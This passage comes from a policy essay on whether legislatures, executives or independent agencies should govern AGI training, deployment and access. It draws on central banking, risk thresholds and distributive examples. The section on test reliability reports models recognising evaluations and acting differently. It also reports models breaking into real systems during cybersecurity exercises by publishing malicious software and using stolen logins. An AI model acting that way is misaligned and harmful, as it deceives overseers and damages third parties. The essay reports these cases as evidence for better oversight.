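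Leah Downey, a political theorist, goes further in *Our Money*, which argues against central bank independence. She accepts that governments need experts and that legislatures must delegate work to them. She objects to arrangements designed to keep the legislature away afterwards. She argues for what she calls iterative governance, in which the legislature knows that it has power over a policy and regularly shows it. Voters can steer policy over time only if their representatives keep using that power.

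Tucker also wants legislators to review what they have delegated, but he wants a stable regime that they rarely change. Downey thinks a legislature that leaves a mandate alone for thirty years has a serious problem, even if the agency performs well. Its members may no longer understand the policy well enough to change it, and the agency's good record gives them little reason to learn.

#### Laws that expire

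A legislature can force itself to revisit its decision by setting the law to expire. For example, an AGI authority's powers might end after two years unless legislators voted to renew them. This would also weaken Gorsuch's ratchet, because Congress could recover the power by doing nothing and the president would have no bill to veto.

American central banking provides a discouraging precedent. Congress let the charter of the First Bank of the United States lapse in 1811. Severe financial instability followed the War of 1812, and Congress chartered the Second Bank in 1816. In 1832 President Andrew Jackson vetoed a bill to renew its charter. The country then had no central bank for about 80 years and suffered five major financial panics, for which the Supreme Court holds Jackson's campaign partly responsible. A firm that wanted to get rid of an AGI regulator would only need to help one president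 block its renewal.

If developers can do as they like once the law expires, opponents of regulation can wait for that to happen. If developers instead lose their permission to train more powerful models, they and the government both have a reason to go back to the legislature and make their case. The English parliament used the second arrangement to control the army. From 1689 it gave the crown legal power to discipline soldiers for only about a year at a time, so a king who wanted an army had to keep asking parliament to renew that power.

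In *AGI and Democracy* (2024), the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alex Pascal, a former White House adviser, ask whether democracies should allow the pursuit of AGI at all. Most AI policy proposals would limit how companies build and use their systems, on the assumption that the companies will go ahead. Lazar and Pascal think a democracy must also decide whether they should. A few firms chose the goal of building AGI, but if they succeed, AGI will change the work and political power of people who never agreed to it.

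This argument applies mainly to permission to train. An agency that examined each training run separately might never consider whether AGI should be built, since each new model would be only a little more capable than the last. It could approve twenty runs on good technical grounds and so bring about AGI without anyone having decided to.

Democracies didn't vote on electricity or the internet before companies built them, and nobody could have predicted the consequences well enough to hold a sensible vote. This is a fair objection to Lazar and Pascal's argument, but companies introduced those technologies gradually, and governments could regulate them as problems appeared. How far the argument succeeds depends on whether governments would have that much time with AGI. A legislature could also consent in stages, without having to forecast the whole future.

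### Whom the public trusts

Opinion polls don't clearly favour elected control. *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2019) reports a June 2018 survey of Americans' confidence in various organisations to manage the development and use of AI in the public's best interests. Only 26 per cent had a fair amount or a great deal of confidence in the federal government, compared with 41 per cent for the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit founded by technology companies. In an August 2024 Pew Research Center survey, 62 per cent had little or no confidence that the US government would regulate AI effectively. When Gallup asked in spring 2025 who should test AI systems for safety, independent experts were the most popular answer, at 72 per cent, well ahead of the government.

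All three polls predate the events of 2026, and none asked whether the president, Congress or an insulated agency should decide whether to build or release AGI. Someone who distrusts "the government" might want an independent body, or might want voters to have more control over the officials they already have. The Gallup result is the most useful because it concerns a specific task, testing. It fits the view that testing is the AGI decision best suited to experts, and respondents could still want politicians to decide what happens after the tests.

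### How well elections control AGI decisions

Both versions of the case for elected control assume that voters can reward and punish politicians for what they do about AI. Elections do this only crudely. For example, June's export controls on Anthropic's models lasted less than three weeks, while the next national election was in November and the president wasn't on the ballot.

Elections also decide AI policy together with taxes, immigration, health care and everything else, so a government can gain votes from a decision that most people dislike. Suppose that 60 per cent of voters oppose the release of a model and 40 per cent support it. If the issue decides the vote of one opponent in ten and one supporter in four, the government loses 6 per cent of the vote and gains 10 per cent by releasing the model. The minority would then have more influence than the majority because it cares more,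 and the people who care most about AI include those who expect to make money from it.

Secrecy is a further problem, especially for the executive version. Hamilton thought a single president was safer partly because the public could easily discover his misconduct. But he also praised the single president's ability to act with "secrecy" and "dispatch", and Roberts's opinion quotes him on both points. For most policies, a government can combine secrecy with accountability by acting quietly and explaining itself later. But AGI decisions may stay secret for years because they involve military uses or weaknesses that attackers could exploit. The unpublished August framework and the vague order to Anthropic are early examples. Voters know that the president is responsible for such decisions, but they may not know whether he has done anything wrong.

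Defenders of elected control can reply that voters can replace an elected leader more easily than they can change an independent body's mandate. Americans can replace a president at an election whose date he can't move. To change an independent agency's mandate, they need a majority in both houses of Congress and a president who will sign the bill, or two thirds of both houses if he won't. To replace the agency's board members, they may have to wait years for terms to end. The European Central Bank's mandate is even harder to change, because it is in the EU's treaties, which every member state must agree to amend. Voters who are badly informed about AI today may be better informed in four years, when they can vote again.

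This reply is persuasive for any decision that the next government can reverse. A new president can widen access to a model, lift a halt or tighten a safety standard, but can't recover a model that a predecessor gave to another country. Presidents also have the most freedom to act in foreign affairs. The reply assumes, too, that the next election will be fair, and a self-interested incumbent with AGI might prevent that.

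The legislative version handles these problems better, because a legislature can vote on AI separately from other issues and needn't wait for an election. It also includes opposition members, who have an incentive to look for the government's mistakes. But legislators currently depend on the executive and the companies for most of what they know about the strongest models, which limits what they can judge. Congress could require both to give test results to its committees, in secret where necessary, and could employ its own testers to check them.

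## Whether AGI safety can be given a measurable objective

A legislature that employs its own testers still has to tell them what to measure, and an independent AGI authority would also have to know what to measure. Tucker takes the narrow view that an agency may decide only if outsiders can check whether it has met its objective. Pettit thinks a conflict of interest can justify delegation even without such a check. If AGI safety could be given an objective as clear as an inflation target, both views would allow an independent body to pursue it, and their disagreement would hardly matter for safety decisions.

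### An inflation target and a safety target

| | Inflation target | AGI safety target |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on the aim | Wide, except on how many jobs to risk for it | Wide on avoiding catastrophe, poor on anything more specific |
| A number | Commonly 2 per cent a year | None that developers or governments share |
| An independent measurer | A statistical office | Mostly the developers, or testers who depend on them for access |
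| How soon results show | Monthly figures | Perhaps only when a disaster happens |
| Reversing an error | Usually possible at a later meeting | Possible for a model on the developer's servers, impossible for a published one |

The general aim of avoiding an AI catastrophe is as widely shared as the aim of stable prices, but people start to disagree when it has to be written into law. Wallsten (2026), in *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development*, finds at least four meanings of "AI safety": making systems pursue their intended goals, testing for dangerous capabilities, making products reliable, and designing institutions to govern the technology. An agency could do well at one of these and badly at another.

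A law can narrow the aim of AGI safety. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a federal framework that confines safety to severe risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control over AI, and AI that speeds up its own development. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) points out that this leaves out privacy, discrimination, fraud and lost jobs, though it accepts that a narrow mandate is easier to administer. A narrower aim is also easier to agree on, but nobody has an accepted way to measure loss of control or self-improvement, so the agency still can't show that it has succeeded.

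Other dangerous industries do have numerical safety limits. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) gives two examples. In American aviation, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In British nuclear power, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. The Federal Aviation Administration, not the aircraft makers, decides how often catastrophic accidents may happen. A safety agency can therefore work to a numerical limit in principle. But aviation regulators have much better evidence than an AGI authority would have about a new model, because aircraft fly for many millions of hours and engineers can test their parts separately.

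A less obvious difference is who does the measuring. A central bank doesn't normally calculate the inflation rate by which the public judges it. In AI, the companies hold the models and employ most of the people who know how to test them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026) notes that outside testers get access at a company's discretion, one release at a time and under a non-disclosure agreement. Under OpenAI's proposal, a government centre would write the methods for measuring self-improvement, but in collaboration with the developers and using their data. Khan objects that whoever defines this benchmark also defines what counts as dangerous.

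Some errors are easier to reverse than others. When the US government restricted Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic switched it off within hours. Nobody can switch off a model whose weights (the numbers that make it work) are already on thousands of private computers, and withdrawing a model doesn't undo the harm it has done.

### Thresholds, incident counts and risk ceilings

An AGI authority could aim to keep models below a capability threshold, get good test results, keep the number of incidents low, or keep the estimated risk of catastrophe under a ceiling.

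Developers' own safety frameworks rely mostly on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that call for extra precautions. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model reaches one threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic technical education to make and use biological or chemical weapons. Another threshold is reached if AI could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or has doubled the pace of AI progress.

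Anthropic concedes in the policy that it can't yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has crossed one of these thresholds. In February 2026 the company decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier threshold for automated research, but said that ruling out that it had with confidence required assessments "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026). *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) finds the same weakness across the industry, where phrases such as "meaningful uplift" in making biological weapons identify a real danger but are too vague to enforce consistently.

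Anthropic can also rewrite its thresholds. It issued five versions of the policy between February and July 2026, and in May it revised the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. Such changes may be sensible while people are still learning about the risks, but they can make it harder to hold the company to its thresholds, just as it would be hard to hold a central bank to its inflation target if the bank could redefine inflation.

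Even a precise threshold for what a model can do captures only part of the risk. Ziosi and colleagues object that thresholds often leave out outside factors, such as who might attack and how. A powerful model behind strong safeguards may be less dangerous than a weaker one that anyone can download and modify.

Counting incidents measures things that have gone wrong, but somebody has to define an incident. Khan compares this with a 2022 US law on reporting cyberattacks, which still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years later. The OECD's public monitor of AI incidents and hazards has an entry, *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), that records news about a company's risk report, so a developer can add to the count by being frank about danger.

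The incident count also depends on how hard people look. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts of its models' work, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which the models had broken into real computer systems. It later found a fourth in transcripts that the first search had missed. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. A company that searched less thoroughly would have found fewer incidents and so had a better record. For the worst risks, the count may stay at zero until the event that the agency exists to prevent has happened.

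A ceiling on estimated risk comes closest to what the public cares about, because it covers both the likelihood and the severity of harm. *Affirmative safety* (2024) proposes requiring developers to show that certain risks stay below limits set by a regulator. But nobody can observe the risk itself. A model that runs for a year without a disaster may have had a risk of 0.01 per cent or 5 per cent.

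Anthropic currently states its overall conclusions about this risk in words. In February 2026 it called the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible". Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April, rated the risk from a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, as very low but higher than before. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August the company raised its broad estimate of the risk from misalignment (AI acting against its developers' intentions) to "low", partly because of the break-ins. These ratings show that Anthropic thinks the risk has risen, but an outsider can't tell whether "low" is above or below 1 per cent.

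Many developers ask how much risk a model adds to some baseline instead of estimating total risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company that sets its thresholds by how far its AI would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. Other baselines include a developer's previous model and its competitors' models. Ziosi and colleagues warn that total risk can then grow without anyone noticing. If each of ten releases adds 0.2 percentage points to the yearly risk, each may look acceptable, but together they add 2 points.

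### How reliable the tests are

Thresholds and risk estimates both depend heavily on test results, so it matters how well tests predict what a model will do in use. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mostly discouraging.

A test stops measuring progress once models get nearly everything right, because their scores have little room to rise. This has already made it harder to judge whether one threshold has been crossed. In August 2026 Anthropic still thought that AI had not doubled the speed of its research, but it was less confident than before because its most concrete task-based tests had begun to "saturate" (Benzinga, 2026).

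A model can also score well and still be unreliable. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes error-prone models that scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable ones, so some of the harm appeared only in use. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) finds a persistent gap between what benchmarks suggest AI agents can do and what they do dependably. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) finds that measured safety can differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points depending on the format of the questions, enough to move a model across a pass mark.

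An AI model may behave differently when it can recognise a test, whereas inflation doesn't change because a statistician is measuring it. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models a mixture of transcripts from tests and from real use and asked which were which. For a randomly chosen test transcript and real one, the best model rates the test as more test-like about 89 per cent of the time and the weakest models about 76 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Within each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best.

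Researchers can also look inside a model for signs that it thinks it is being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites measurements of one model's internal activity that showed such signs on about 26 per cent of problems in a coding benchmark, but in under 1 per cent of real conversations.

Recognising a test doesn't always change what a model does. *SayDo* (2026), a study of models that control robots, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 per cent of the dangerous tasks in which its written reasoning mentioned a possible test, and in 39 per cent of the others. But the study found no systematic effect on outcomes overall. In one episode, a model reasoned that it was in a simulated test where refusing might be correct, then carried out the dangerous instruction. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research that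 also found little effect, but reports that an outside evaluator once declined to issue an assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

Better tests can reduce the problem. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute reports that models did little better than chance at distinguishing ordinary coding tasks in its test environment from real coding work by its staff. But they could distinguish real use from the institute's more important tests, those for sabotage of safety research.

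#### The break-ins of 2026

The four break-ins by Anthropic's models are the clearest case of tests failing to predict real behaviour. All four happened during cybersecurity exercises built by the same outside partner. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in the main public repository for Python. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database.

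Anthropic admits that its testing before release "did not anticipate" these incidents. It had never run an exercise that had no permitted solution and also mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) and the accompanying July account treated the incidents mainly as operational failures, because the models' written reasoning kept describing the internet as a simulation. By September, Anthropic had concluded that this reasoning was biased and the behaviour reckless. When researchers replayed the Mythos 5 incident with stronger hints that the systems were real, the model mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

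Anthropic then built a simulation of the incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 per cent of runs, and two newer models did so in roughly 30 per cent. The newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so the test can't establish what they would do in real ones.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) argues that tests still have value. Many trials without a failure can be stronger evidence than a single failure, but the number needed rises quickly as the permitted risk falls. If 520 independent trials produce no failure, one can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 0.6 per cent. Showing with the same confidence that it is below one in a million takes about 3 million trials without a failure. Either result applies only to situations like those in the trials, and the break-ins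 happened in situations unlike them.

### How much evidence is enough

Even with better tests, somebody would still have to decide when the evidence is good enough, and that decision is partly a value judgement. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk. Richard Rudner set it out in 1953, and Heather Douglas has developed it more recently.

Evidence never makes a scientific claim certain, so anyone who accepts or rejects one may be wrong. A regulator can approve a dangerous model or refuse a safe one. With a given amount of evidence, a stricter standard for approval makes the first mistake rarer and the second more common. The regulator can't tell from the test results which mistake is worse, so it also has to judge the harm each would do.

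The choice can be put into a formula. Suppose a model brings a benefit *B* if all goes well and a loss *L* if there is a disaster, while refusing it brings neither. If the probability of disaster is *p*, approving the model is worth

*(1 − p)B − pL*

on average. This is positive when

*p < B/(B + L)*

Now suppose that experts put the risk at 0.5 per cent, and that two people disagree only about how bad the disaster would be.

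| Loss compared with benefit | Highest acceptable risk | Average value of approving at a risk of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 99 times | 1% | A gain of 0.5*B* |
| 999 times | 0.1% | A loss of 4*B* |

The first person approves the model and the second rejects it, although they accept the same evidence and the same estimate. Experiments cannot settle their disagreement, which is about how to weigh new medicines and higher incomes against a small chance of mass death, and perhaps about how much people who are not yet born should count.

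Fjørtoft (2023), in *Inductive Risk and the Legitimacy of Non-Majoritarian Institutions*, applies this argument to independent bodies. He concludes that an expert body needs more input from democratic values as its decisions become more uncertain and its mistakes more serious. He thinks values should affect only how much evidence the experts demand, so the public should not vote on facts. He also accepts that grave consequences can be a reason to keep decisions with experts.

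On this account, central banks were never purely technical either. Fjørtoft cites the philosopher Gabriele Contessa's study of the Bank of Canada, which in the 1990s put stable prices above all else in the belief that this would produce a healthy economy. The policy caused or worsened a recession. If the theory behind very low inflation targets is wrong, they can eliminate many jobs, 2.3 million in the United States by one estimate. The difference from AGI is therefore one of degree, but it is large. Economists could see the Canadian recession in the data and argue about its cause, and later governors could choose differently. A regulator that underestimated the risk of an AGI catastrophe might be unable to correct the mistake afterwards.

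The formula leaves out the option of waiting, which can be better than approving a model that passes. For the person who accepts a risk of up to 1 per cent, approving the model now is worth 0.5*B*. If a delay used up a tenth of the benefit but let engineers cut the risk from 0.5 to 0.1 per cent, approving it later would be worth about 0.8*B*. An agency whose only objective was to keep risk below a ceiling would have no reason to ask for that delay. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, makes the more general point that risk depends on how people build and govern AI, so it isn't a fixed probability. His company acted on something like this reasoning in November 2026, when it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could catch up (Eadicicco 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

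### Setting the ratio and leaving the estimate to experts

In his classic 1956 reply to Rudner, Richard Jeffrey argued that scientists needn't accept or reject claims. They can report how probable a claim is and let someone else decide what to do about it. For AGI, the legislature would weigh the harm of a disaster against the benefit and set the limit on the risk at 1 per cent, 0.1 per cent or some other figure. The experts would only estimate the risk. This is close to Debelle and Fischer's division between goals and instruments at central banks.

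This is a good reply when the experts roughly agree. If every competent team puts a model's risk between 0.01 and 0.05 per cent, the model passes under either limit, whichever team's estimate is used.

Suppose that three competent teams study the same model and estimate its risk at 0.05, 0.5 and 3 per cent, while the legislature has set a limit of 1 per cent. The model passes if the regulator uses the middle estimate, but fails if it uses the highest or the average, which is about 1.2 per cent. Whoever chooses how to combine the estimates therefore decides whether the public gets the model, and that choice depends on how cautious one wants to be.

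The legislature could choose the method too. It might require that even the highest estimate fall below the limit, or add a safety margin, as the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI does to allow for flaws in the assessment. This would move another value judgement from the experts to elected politicians. But a legislature can't settle every such judgement in advance. Somebody still has to decide which teams are competent and which disasters to include in the calculation. Fjørtoft, drawing on Douglas, points out that such choices arise throughout a scientific inquiry, from the method to the background assumptions, and that estimates of uncertainty are themselves uncertain.

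Experts already disagree in this way about real models. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that the catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed the argument with access to some unpublished material. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and criticised the rigour of the analysis. This doesn't establish that the risk was high, but it means that a regulator with a legal limit of 1 per cent would have had to decide whether to trust the company's argument before applying the limit.

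Jeffrey's reply therefore works when all the reasonable estimates fall on the same side of the limit. When they fall on both sides, an agency that approves or refuses the model is making part of the political choice itself. It doesn't follow that politicians should make their own estimates, because they have no better evidence and, in Alesina and Tabellini's model, poor measurement alone is no general reason to prefer them. But the agency could let elected politicians see that there was a choice to make by publishing the range of estimates, since a pass or a fail alone would hide it.

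### What would settle the matter

The best evidence that AGI safety can be given a measurable objective would be a record of successful predictions. Before each release, testers could publish how often they expected a defined kind of failure in real use, and an independent body with access to the usage records could later check. If the forecasts held up over several generations of models, an agency would have a target similar to a central bank's inflation target. The break-ins would count as a failed forecast. Separate teams with the same access would also need to produce estimates close enough together to fall on the same side of a legal limit. Finally, the tests would have to be hard for models to distinguish from real use, which may become more difficult to achieve because newer models have generally been better at recognising tests.

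A good record on small failures would still not prove that anyone could predict a catastrophe. Nuclear engineers face a similar problem because severe accidents are rare, so they calculate the risk by tracing how smaller failures could combine. Ziosi and colleagues describe early attempts to do the same for AI, including nine models of cybersecurity risk that break an attack into steps and estimate how much AI helps with each one. Cyberattacks are common enough for researchers to check some of the steps against experience.

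There is no relevant history against which to check a measure of loss of control. A legislature might therefore be able to set an agency a measurable objective for cyberattacks well before it could set one for loss of control, the risk that most distinguishes AGI from earlier technologies.

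## Who gains and who loses from AGI deployment and access decisions

A regulator that weighs a model's total benefit against its total harm treats the public as if it were one person, but the people who benefit from a new model are often not the people it harms. Even an agency that could measure every risk perfectly would have to decide how far one group's gains can justify another group's losses.

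### Side effects and distributive choices

Nearly every policy has distributive side effects. When a central bank raises interest rates, savers gain and borrowers lose. But the bank could choose the rate using figures on prices and output, without knowing who has a mortgage. A distributive choice, by contrast, is mainly about who gains and who loses. For example, a council with ten flats and fifty applicants only has to decide who gets a flat.

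This suggests asking, as a rough test, whether the decision-maker could still do the job without any information that identifies the winners and losers. The central bank mostly could, but the council couldn't. On Majone's narrow view, an independent body may therefore set interest rates, while elected politicians should at least write the rules for allocating flats.

Most access decisions resemble the council's. An official who has to choose 20 companies to receive a model, and knows nothing about the applicants, can only draw lots. The exception is access that serves a further purpose, such as fixing software flaws before attackers find them. A legislature could then write a criterion into law, for instance how many people depend on the software an applicant maintains, and an agency could apply it without caring which firms profit.

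Deployment decisions are harder to classify. An agency can test whether a model would help someone build a weapon without knowing whose jobs the model would replace. But the pace of release affects how many people lose their jobs at once, and no safety test can determine the best pace. Choosing the pace is therefore largely a distributive decision, and even a decision made only on safety grounds has distributive side effects. With AGI, those side effects might be so large that Tucker's ban on delegating "big" distributive choices would apply to them.

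### Release now or in stages

Suppose a model has passed its safety tests, and the government can release it to everyone now or in stages over several years. Releasing it now brings gains worth 100 to some people and losses worth 40 to others. Staged release brings gains of 60 and losses of 5, because people have time to retrain and fewer lose their jobs at once. Releasing it now has the higher net gain, 60 against 55.

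That total counts a loss exactly as much as a gain of the same size. If *w* is the weight on losses, the two options are worth:

*release now: 100 − 40w*

*staged release: 60 − 5w*

They are equal when 40 = 35*w*, so *w* is 8/7, or about 1.14. Staged release is better at any higher weight.

| Weight on losses | Release now | Staged release |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 55 |
| 1.14 | 54.3 | 54.3 |
| 1.5 | 40 | 52.5 |
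| 2 | 20 | 50 |

One reason to give losses more weight is that money matters more to people who have less of it. Economists often assume that an extra pound is worth half as much to someone who is twice as rich. For small gains and losses, the weight on losses is then the gainers' income divided by the losers' income, so staged release is better if the gainers are more than 14 per cent richer. But one can also assume that the value of an extra pound falls faster or more slowly. Some people would also give losses extra weight because they think nobody should have to bear a loss so that someone else can benefit. Others would reply that nobody has a right to keep a job that a machine does better.

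Economists can try to estimate the four gains and losses, and surveys can measure what weight people favour, but no technical fact determines the right weight. An agency that chooses immediate release because the total is higher has chosen a weight of 1, even if its staff think they have only added up the figures.

An agency doesn't always have to decide how much weight to give each group's interests. If release now brought gains of only 55 and the same losses of 40, staged release would be better for both groups, and the agency could reject release now on that basis. It could also calculate and publish the break-even weight. Most people would probably agree on release now if that weight were 10, but at 1.14 reasonable people will disagree, and elected politicians should make the choice.

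### Jobs and profits

The size of the gains and losses depends heavily on what happens to the people whose work AGI takes over. Suppose that a firm pays 100 clerks £50,000 a year each, or £5 million in all. A developer offers to do the same work with AI for £1 million, and running the system costs the developer £100,000. The yearly effects depend on whether the clerks find other work:

| | Clerks find other jobs at £40,000 | Clerks find no other work |
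|---|---|---|
| Clerks | −£1.0 million | −£5.0 million |
| The firm's owners or customers | +£4.0 million | +£4.0 million |
| The AI developer | +£0.9 million | +£0.9 million |
| Total | +£3.9 million | −£0.1 million |

The £4 million goes to customers if competition forces the firm to cut its prices, and to the owners if it doesn't. The developer's profit goes to its shareholders, who may live in another country and pay their taxes there.

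If the clerks find other jobs, the winners could compensate them fully and keep most of the gain. If they don't, there is no overall gain to share, leaving aside any value they get from their free time, because the clerks produce nothing and the same work now has an extra running cost. When machines took over work in the past, most people eventually found other work that machines could not do. AGI can by definition do most cognitive work, so we can't assume that this will happen again.

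A safety agency has no special knowledge of how quickly displaced clerks find new jobs or how much competition their former employers face. It would need labour economists as well as model testers just to estimate the total effect, before anyone discussed how much weight to give losses.

### What early access is worth

In a staged access programme, a developer gives a restricted model to selected organisations first, and sometimes never releases it more widely. Anthropic does this for its Mythos models through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI has a similar programme called Daybreak. The main justification is cyber defence. The same model can help one person repair a software flaw and another exploit it, so defenders benefit from a head start. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports that in May 2026, sources at leading AI companies gave this reason for working with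 the White House. They also wanted to avoid more drastic government action.

At first the developers chose their own partners. By July the government had to approve both partner lists, according to Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (2026), which cites a CNBC story with two unnamed sources. The White House calls the arrangement voluntary, but CNBC's sources dispute this. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that Anthropic had planned to give Mythos to 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, and that the Commerce Department can still withdraw access. Fortune reported that the unpublished August framework keeps the names of its "trusted partners" secret, and smaller AI developers were unhappy about the arrangement.

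Part of the value of early access comes from competitors not having it. Suppose two firms make the same product for £100 and compete until the price is £100. A new model then lets a firm make it for £80.

- If both firms get the model, they compete the price down to £80, and customers gain £20 on every sale.
- If only one firm gets it, that firm can charge just under £100, take all the sales and keep nearly the whole £20. Its competitor's workers lose their jobs.

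The model cuts the cost of each sale by the same amount in both cases. But an official has moved the gain from customers to the owners of one firm by choosing who gets access. Measurements of the model's safety or ability are irrelevant to whether that was right.

A short head start may not be worth much. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the 26 June limits on GPT-5.6 "bad news", but the Center for American Progress, a think tank, cites an 8 July report that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch. The selected customers therefore had exclusive access for about two weeks. Few firms could take over a market in that time, but a security company could fix many flaws. If a future system could do a year's research in two weeks, the same head start would be worth far more.

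A public agency with exclusive access to AGI would mainly gain power over the people and organisations it deals with. If a tax authority had AGI but taxpayers and their lawyers did not, it could investigate and argue cases in ways that nobody outside could match. Tucker's criteria rule out delegating decisions that materially shift political power, and this would apply even if the agency used the model only for lawful purposes.

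People on the same political side disagree about who should get access. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) describes a split over whether national security matters more than keeping American AI companies ahead of Chinese ones. Trump's former adviser David Sacks warned that restricting the best models could undercut the president's strategy. Some of this disagreement is factual, such as how quickly Chinese developers could catch up. But someone also has to decide how much security to give up for a commercial lead, and expertise in testing models doesn't settle that.

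### Dietsch's objection

Dietsch (2019) argues in *Independent Agencies, Distribution, and Legitimacy* that monetary policy now has such significant distributive consequences that consistently barring independent bodies from making distributive choices would mean ending central bank independence. He thinks that would be as undesirable as leaving the consequences unchecked. He agrees that independent agencies need limits on their discretion, but wants institutional arrangements that address the distributive effects while keeping the benefits of delegation.

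Tucker accepts most of the facts behind this objection. Surprise inflation can move wealth between generations. A central bank that lends to firms in a crisis can favor some firms over others, and its choice of which assets to accept as security affects who can borrow. He answers that any major distributive effects should be part of the mandate from the start, so that officials don't choose them. He also wants the central bank to keep its operations as small and simple as its objective allows, and to refuse loans to firms that it knows are fundamentally insolvent.

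A legislature could apply Tucker's answer to deployment in at least two ways. It could set the weight on losses, say at 1.5, and tell the agency to choose the option with the highest weighted total, which in the example is staged release. Or it could set a ceiling on losses, such as 10, and let the agency choose the option with the largest gains among those whose losses are below the ceiling, which is again staged release. A weight takes better account of large gains, but a ceiling is easier to explain to voters, and Tucker thinks legislators should be able to explain what they have delegated.

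Both methods depend on legislators foreseeing the main effects, which they failed to do when central banks began buying bonds on a huge scale. Legislators would need to revisit the number, and the agency would need to tell them when its estimates had moved far outside the range they expected.

Dietsch's objection succeeds against a strict rule that no decision with large distributive effects may be delegated, but it gives much less support to delegating access decisions. A central bank that ignored distribution would still have to control inflation, but an agency that rations a model among competing firms may have no task other than distribution. If the legislature hasn't said what the rationing is for, Tucker's answer doesn't help, because there is no mandate to build the distribution into.

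### A payment board with no members

In the United States, the Affordable Care Act of 2010 provided for a politically insulated body, the Independent Payment Advisory Board, to slow the growth of spending per person in Medicare, the public health insurance programme mainly for people over 65. The Congressional Research Service's *The Independent Payment Advisory Board (IPAB)* (2017) explains that the president would appoint 15 experts, with the Senate's consent, for up to two six-year terms. Supporters hoped that the experts would make unpopular decisions that lobbyists could otherwise block.

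The board's yearly procedure had four steps:

1. Medicare's chief actuary forecasts how fast spending per person will grow and compares the forecast with a target in the law.
2. If growth is above the target, the actuary sets an amount to save.
3. The board proposes how to save it.
4. The health secretary carries out the proposal automatically, unless Congress passes its own plan with at least the same savings.

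Congress had already made the largest choice about who would bear the cuts when it barred the board from rationing care, raising taxes or premiums, restricting benefits, or changing who qualified for Medicare. These limits gave patients considerable protection, so most of the cuts would fall on those whom Medicare pays. The law exempted some of them, including hospitals, until 2020. The budget office expected savings of 15.5 billion dollars between 2015 and 2019, about 0.4 per cent of Medicare spending.

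No president ever appointed a member to the Independent Payment Advisory Board (IPAB), because spending grew too slowly to require a proposal. In 2016 the actuary forecast growth of 2.21 per cent a year, just below the target of 2.33 per cent. The House of Representatives voted for repeal in November 2017, according to KFF's *FAQs* (2017), and President Trump signed the repeal into law on 9 February 2018. AJMC's *Goodbye, IPAB* (2018) reports that almost every healthcare and medical group had opposed the board. The American anesthesiologists' society objected to its "non-elected and unaccountable appointees" and said the cuts would fall disproportionately on doctors (ASA, 2018). Repeal had support from both parties, although the budget office expected it to add 17.5 billion dollars to federal spending over ten years, according to Eli's Hospice Insider.

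The board's history shows how weak insulation can be when the losers know who they are, though not whether the board would have decided well, because it never made a decision. Unlike the members of Congress who approved the base-closure procedure, doctors knew from the start that they would be among the losers, so they had eight years to lobby against the board. An authority over AGI deployment would face similar opposition from any profession that expected to lose work, and from developers if it chose to delay.

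The law also had a weakness that an AGI authority should avoid. If the board failed to act, the health secretary had to write the proposal. A president who wanted control over the cuts could therefore have left the board empty and let the secretary, a member of his own cabinet, make them.

### NICE and the price of a healthy year

Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) has made distributive choices for more than two decades by deciding whether new medicines are good enough value for the National Health Service (NHS) in England to fund routinely. The NHS must normally start paying for a medicine within three months of a favourable recommendation. NICE measures benefits in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). One QALY is a year of full health, or a longer period in worse health that counts as equivalent.

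NICE compares a medicine's extra cost per quality-adjusted life year with a threshold. It had no explicit threshold when the government created it in 1999. In 2004 it adopted a range of £20,000 to £30,000, based on its committees' past decisions, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *NICE cost effectiveness threshold regulations* (2025). Ministers had no legal power to change this range. An unelected board therefore decided how much the NHS should pay for a year of healthy life.

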